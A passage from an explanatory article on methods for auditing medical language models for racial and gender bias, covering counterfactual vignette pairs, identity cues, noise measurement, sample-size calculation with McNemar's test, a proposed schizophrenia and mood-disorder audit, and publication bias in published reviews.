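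Researchers then write the counterfactual pairs, where a small mistake can invalidate the test. In a pilot with four cases, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a model's answer about caution over controlled drugs changed in three of them when the patient became a Black woman on Medicaid. They then found that the reference version of that step contained an extra sentence or two about the cases being synthetic, which made the comparison worthless regardless of the statistical results. A program that compares the final prompts word by word can catch this kind of mistake.

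Each identity needs several names, because a single name can have associations of its own, as the name Greg Baker did for Gemma 3. Even with several names, a test also needs other kinds of cue. Tonneau and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They indicated the user's race with a name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation with a real person of that race, or African American Vernacular English.

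Three separate lists of names produced almost identical results, but different kinds of cue often did not. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results for which race the model favoured. A study that used only one cue would have found a different direction of bias from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender. None of the requests concerned psychiatric diagnosis, but there is no obvious reason to expect more consistent results there.

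If changing the patient's name has no effect on a model's answers, the model may be fair, or it may not have connected the name with a race. Researchers can check whether it made the connection by asking it separately to identify the patient's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit label, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names.

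Checking whether a model identifies a user's race from dialect is useful but not conclusive. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its responses differed more between the dialect and standard English than those of the other two models. The grammar or the simpler wording may have caused the differences. In either case, a Black patient who writes that way would receive different advice, but the remedy might depend on the cause.

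### Measuring noise and scoring the answers

The next step is to measure the noise floor, which is how often a model's decision changes when the same prompt is repeated. It can vary almost as much from one type of decision to another within a single model as it does between models. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one model's decision about intensive care changed in 2.2% of repeated pairs and its decision about caution over controlled drugs changed in 17.9%, so an average would describe neither well. They recommend repeating both versions of each pair in random order, so that a change in an online model partway through the audit does not affect one group more than the other.

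In their pilot, the model changed 6 of its 24 decisions when they changed the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, but it also changed 5 when they resent the original version unchanged. Without that repeat run, the 6 changes would have looked like strong evidence of bias.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer every time. It eliminated the disagreements between repeated runs in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but an online model still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. More importantly, an audit should use the same settings as the product that patients or clinicians will use, because a test at temperature 0 does not measure how the product behaves at a higher temperature.

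Researchers can also repeat a prompt several times and take the majority answer. With five runs, this removed 39% of the noise from one model. This is reasonable if the product will also take a majority vote, but otherwise it makes the model look more stable than it will be in use.

A complete audit scores at least the main diagnosis, any additional diagnoses, the recommended treatment, and the wording. Pendse's audit found little racial difference in accuracy but some in the additional diagnoses, and models in other studies recommended different treatment for pain they had rated equally. Researchers have to define each outcome before they start. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave the models no criteria for when to be cautious about controlled drugs, so some of the apparent noise in that decision may have come from the vague question.

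Wording is the hardest outcome to score automatically. Zhu and colleagues counted symptom words in GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations and found an average of 6.3 when the model missed PTSD and 4.7 when it recognised it. They suggest that the model identified symptoms but gave them too little weight when a person was also coping well or had family support.

A simpler possibility is that a keyword search counted symptoms that were mentioned only as absent. An example explanation in the article includes the phrase "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness", and a keyword search would count all three as evidence of symptoms. People who do not know the patient's identity should therefore check any automatic count by reading a sample of the answers.

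Each additional outcome or identity tested raises the chance of a false positive. Researchers can limit this by naming one main outcome in advance and correcting the others for the number of tests. They also need a test of direction, such as McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs that changed in each direction. To show that a model is fair, they should use an equivalence test and decide before seeing the results how large a difference they would still count as negligible.

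### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose that a model diagnoses schizophrenia 5 percentage points more often in Black patients, and that its answers differ in 15% of pairs. In 10% of pairs, only the Black patient receives the diagnosis, and in 5%, only the White patient does. The standard formula for McNemar's test gives the number of pairs needed:

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

Here d is the share of pairs that differ (0.15) and δ is the difference to detect (0.05). The value 1.96 is for a 5% significance level, and 0.842 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. This gives (0.759 + 0.323)² / 0.0025, or about 470 pairs. Each pair must come from a distinct case.

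Testing a noisier model takes more cases, about 750 if its answers differ in 24% of pairs. Testing four main outcomes instead of one, with a simple correction for multiple comparisons, raises the original figure to about 670. Showing equivalence within 5 points takes about 515 cases, assuming the true difference is zero and the answers differ in 15% of pairs.

Running six cases hundreds of times each measures the model's response to those cases very precisely, but gives little information about its response to others. If the effect of race varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average effect across six cases is at least 20/√6, or 8.2 points, however many times researchers run them. With 470 cases, the variation between cases contributes only 0.9 points to the standard error. Rewording the same six cases doesn't solve the problem,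 because the clinical content stays the same.

With only six cases, a test that treats the case as its unit also cannot produce a p-value below 0.031. If race has no effect, each case is equally likely to lean towards either patient, so the chance that all six lean the same way is 2 in 64. Young and Matthews compared seven identities with a White man, so after correction for multiple comparisons, at least one p-value had to fall below about 0.007 for any difference to be significant. Their six original cases could not have met that threshold, which is why they relied mainly on the 50 Q-Pain cases.

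The share of pairs that will differ is hard to predict from a small pilot. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated how many cases they would need to expect 25 disagreements from noise alone. They estimated 184 based on 4 cases and 289 based on 16.

### A proposed audit of schizophrenia and mood disorders

These methods could show whether models mistake mood disorders for schizophrenia more often in Black patients. Researchers would recruit Black and White patients who had both psychotic symptoms and an episode of depression or mania. They would record new structured interviews instead of relying on clinical notes. Experts would then diagnose each patient from a transcript with every clue to race removed, and review the diagnosis after a year of follow-up. The researchers would keep recruiting until about 520 patients had a confirmed mood disorder, enough for both a test of difference and an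 equivalence test under the assumptions above.

The researchers would turn each transcript into two vignettes, a clear one that states when the psychotic symptoms occurred and an ambiguous one that leaves this out. They would know the correct diagnosis for both, and could see how much more race influenced the model's diagnosis in the ambiguous version.

The researchers would give the model four versions of every vignette, describing the patient as a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman, whatever the real patient's race. If the model's diagnoses differed between versions, that would show diagnostic bias. The researchers could also compare vignettes based on real Black patients with those based on real White patients, while keeping the stated race and gender the same. If the model made more errors on the cases from Black patients, it would be handling their symptoms less well.

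Half of the prompts would state the patient's race and sex, and the other half would signal them only through names and pronouns, with ten names for each group spread across the cases. Running each prompt five times would produce 41,600 answers per model for the patients with mood disorders. Young and Matthews paid at most $6.81 for 3,120 answers from an online model. At that rate, the whole test would cost less than $200 per model, though longer cases and the most capable models would cost more. Recruiting and interviewing the patients would be by far the largest expense.

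The main outcome would be whether the model's first diagnosis was schizophrenia. The researchers would count schizoaffective disorder separately, because grouping it with schizophrenia or mood disorders could change the result. They would also ask the model for the probability of each diagnosis, and record whether schizophrenia appeared anywhere in its list. They would check whether it recommended an antipsychotic without treatment for the mood disorder, whether it mentioned the mood symptoms, and whether it called Black patients "guarded" or "hostile" more often than other patients.

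Some of the patients would turn out to have schizophrenia, and their cases are just as important because a model that avoided the diagnosis in Black patients would do well on the mood disorder cases but miss schizophrenia in the Black patients who have it. The proportion of patients with schizophrenia would also provide an independent base rate. If that proportion was the same among Black and White patients with similar ambiguous vignettes, the base rate would not justify the model treating them differently.

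Psychiatrists would judge the ambiguous vignettes too. Each of the 520 cases has four versions, which gives 2,080 vignettes, so 260 psychiatrists could each read eight without seeing the same case twice. The researchers would compare how much the patient's race changed the psychiatrists' diagnoses with how much it changed the model's. This would avoid the trauma study's problem, where general accuracy and bias were hard to separate.

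Even this audit would test only how a model judges a written case. Testing whether a chatbot asks Black patients fewer questions about their mood would require complete conversations.

### Why most published studies find bias

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and reported that 22 of them found bias. That count is probably too high, because the review's own table describes four of the studies as finding little or no bias, which leaves at most 20. The review also reports that 10 of 11 studies found racial or ethnic bias, but its text describes three of those 11 as finding no significant racial difference. Several of the 24 studies had little to do with medicine and examined legal language, student advising or the adjectives that Spanish models associate with women.

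The larger problem is publication bias. Researchers are more likely to write up a striking result, and journals are more likely to accept it. Omar and colleagues mention this. Suppose that every study that finds bias is published, but only one in five of those that find none. Two published null results would then represent ten studies, and the true share of studies finding bias would be 22 out of 32, or 69%. If only one null result in ten were published, the share would be 52%.

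Even a corrected figure would not be the proportion of models that are biased, because researchers who make many comparisons may report bias based on only one, and those who test few cases may miss a bias that exists. The count also doesn't show whether the models' errors match those of clinicians or run in the opposite direction.

Preregistration helps because researchers commit to particular tests before they see the results. Young and Matthews cite a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran that varied only names in decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

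Published studies may also provide little information about the products that hospitals buy. Omar and colleagues cite a survey of decision-support tools authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. None of the tools included an evaluation of fairness across patient groups.
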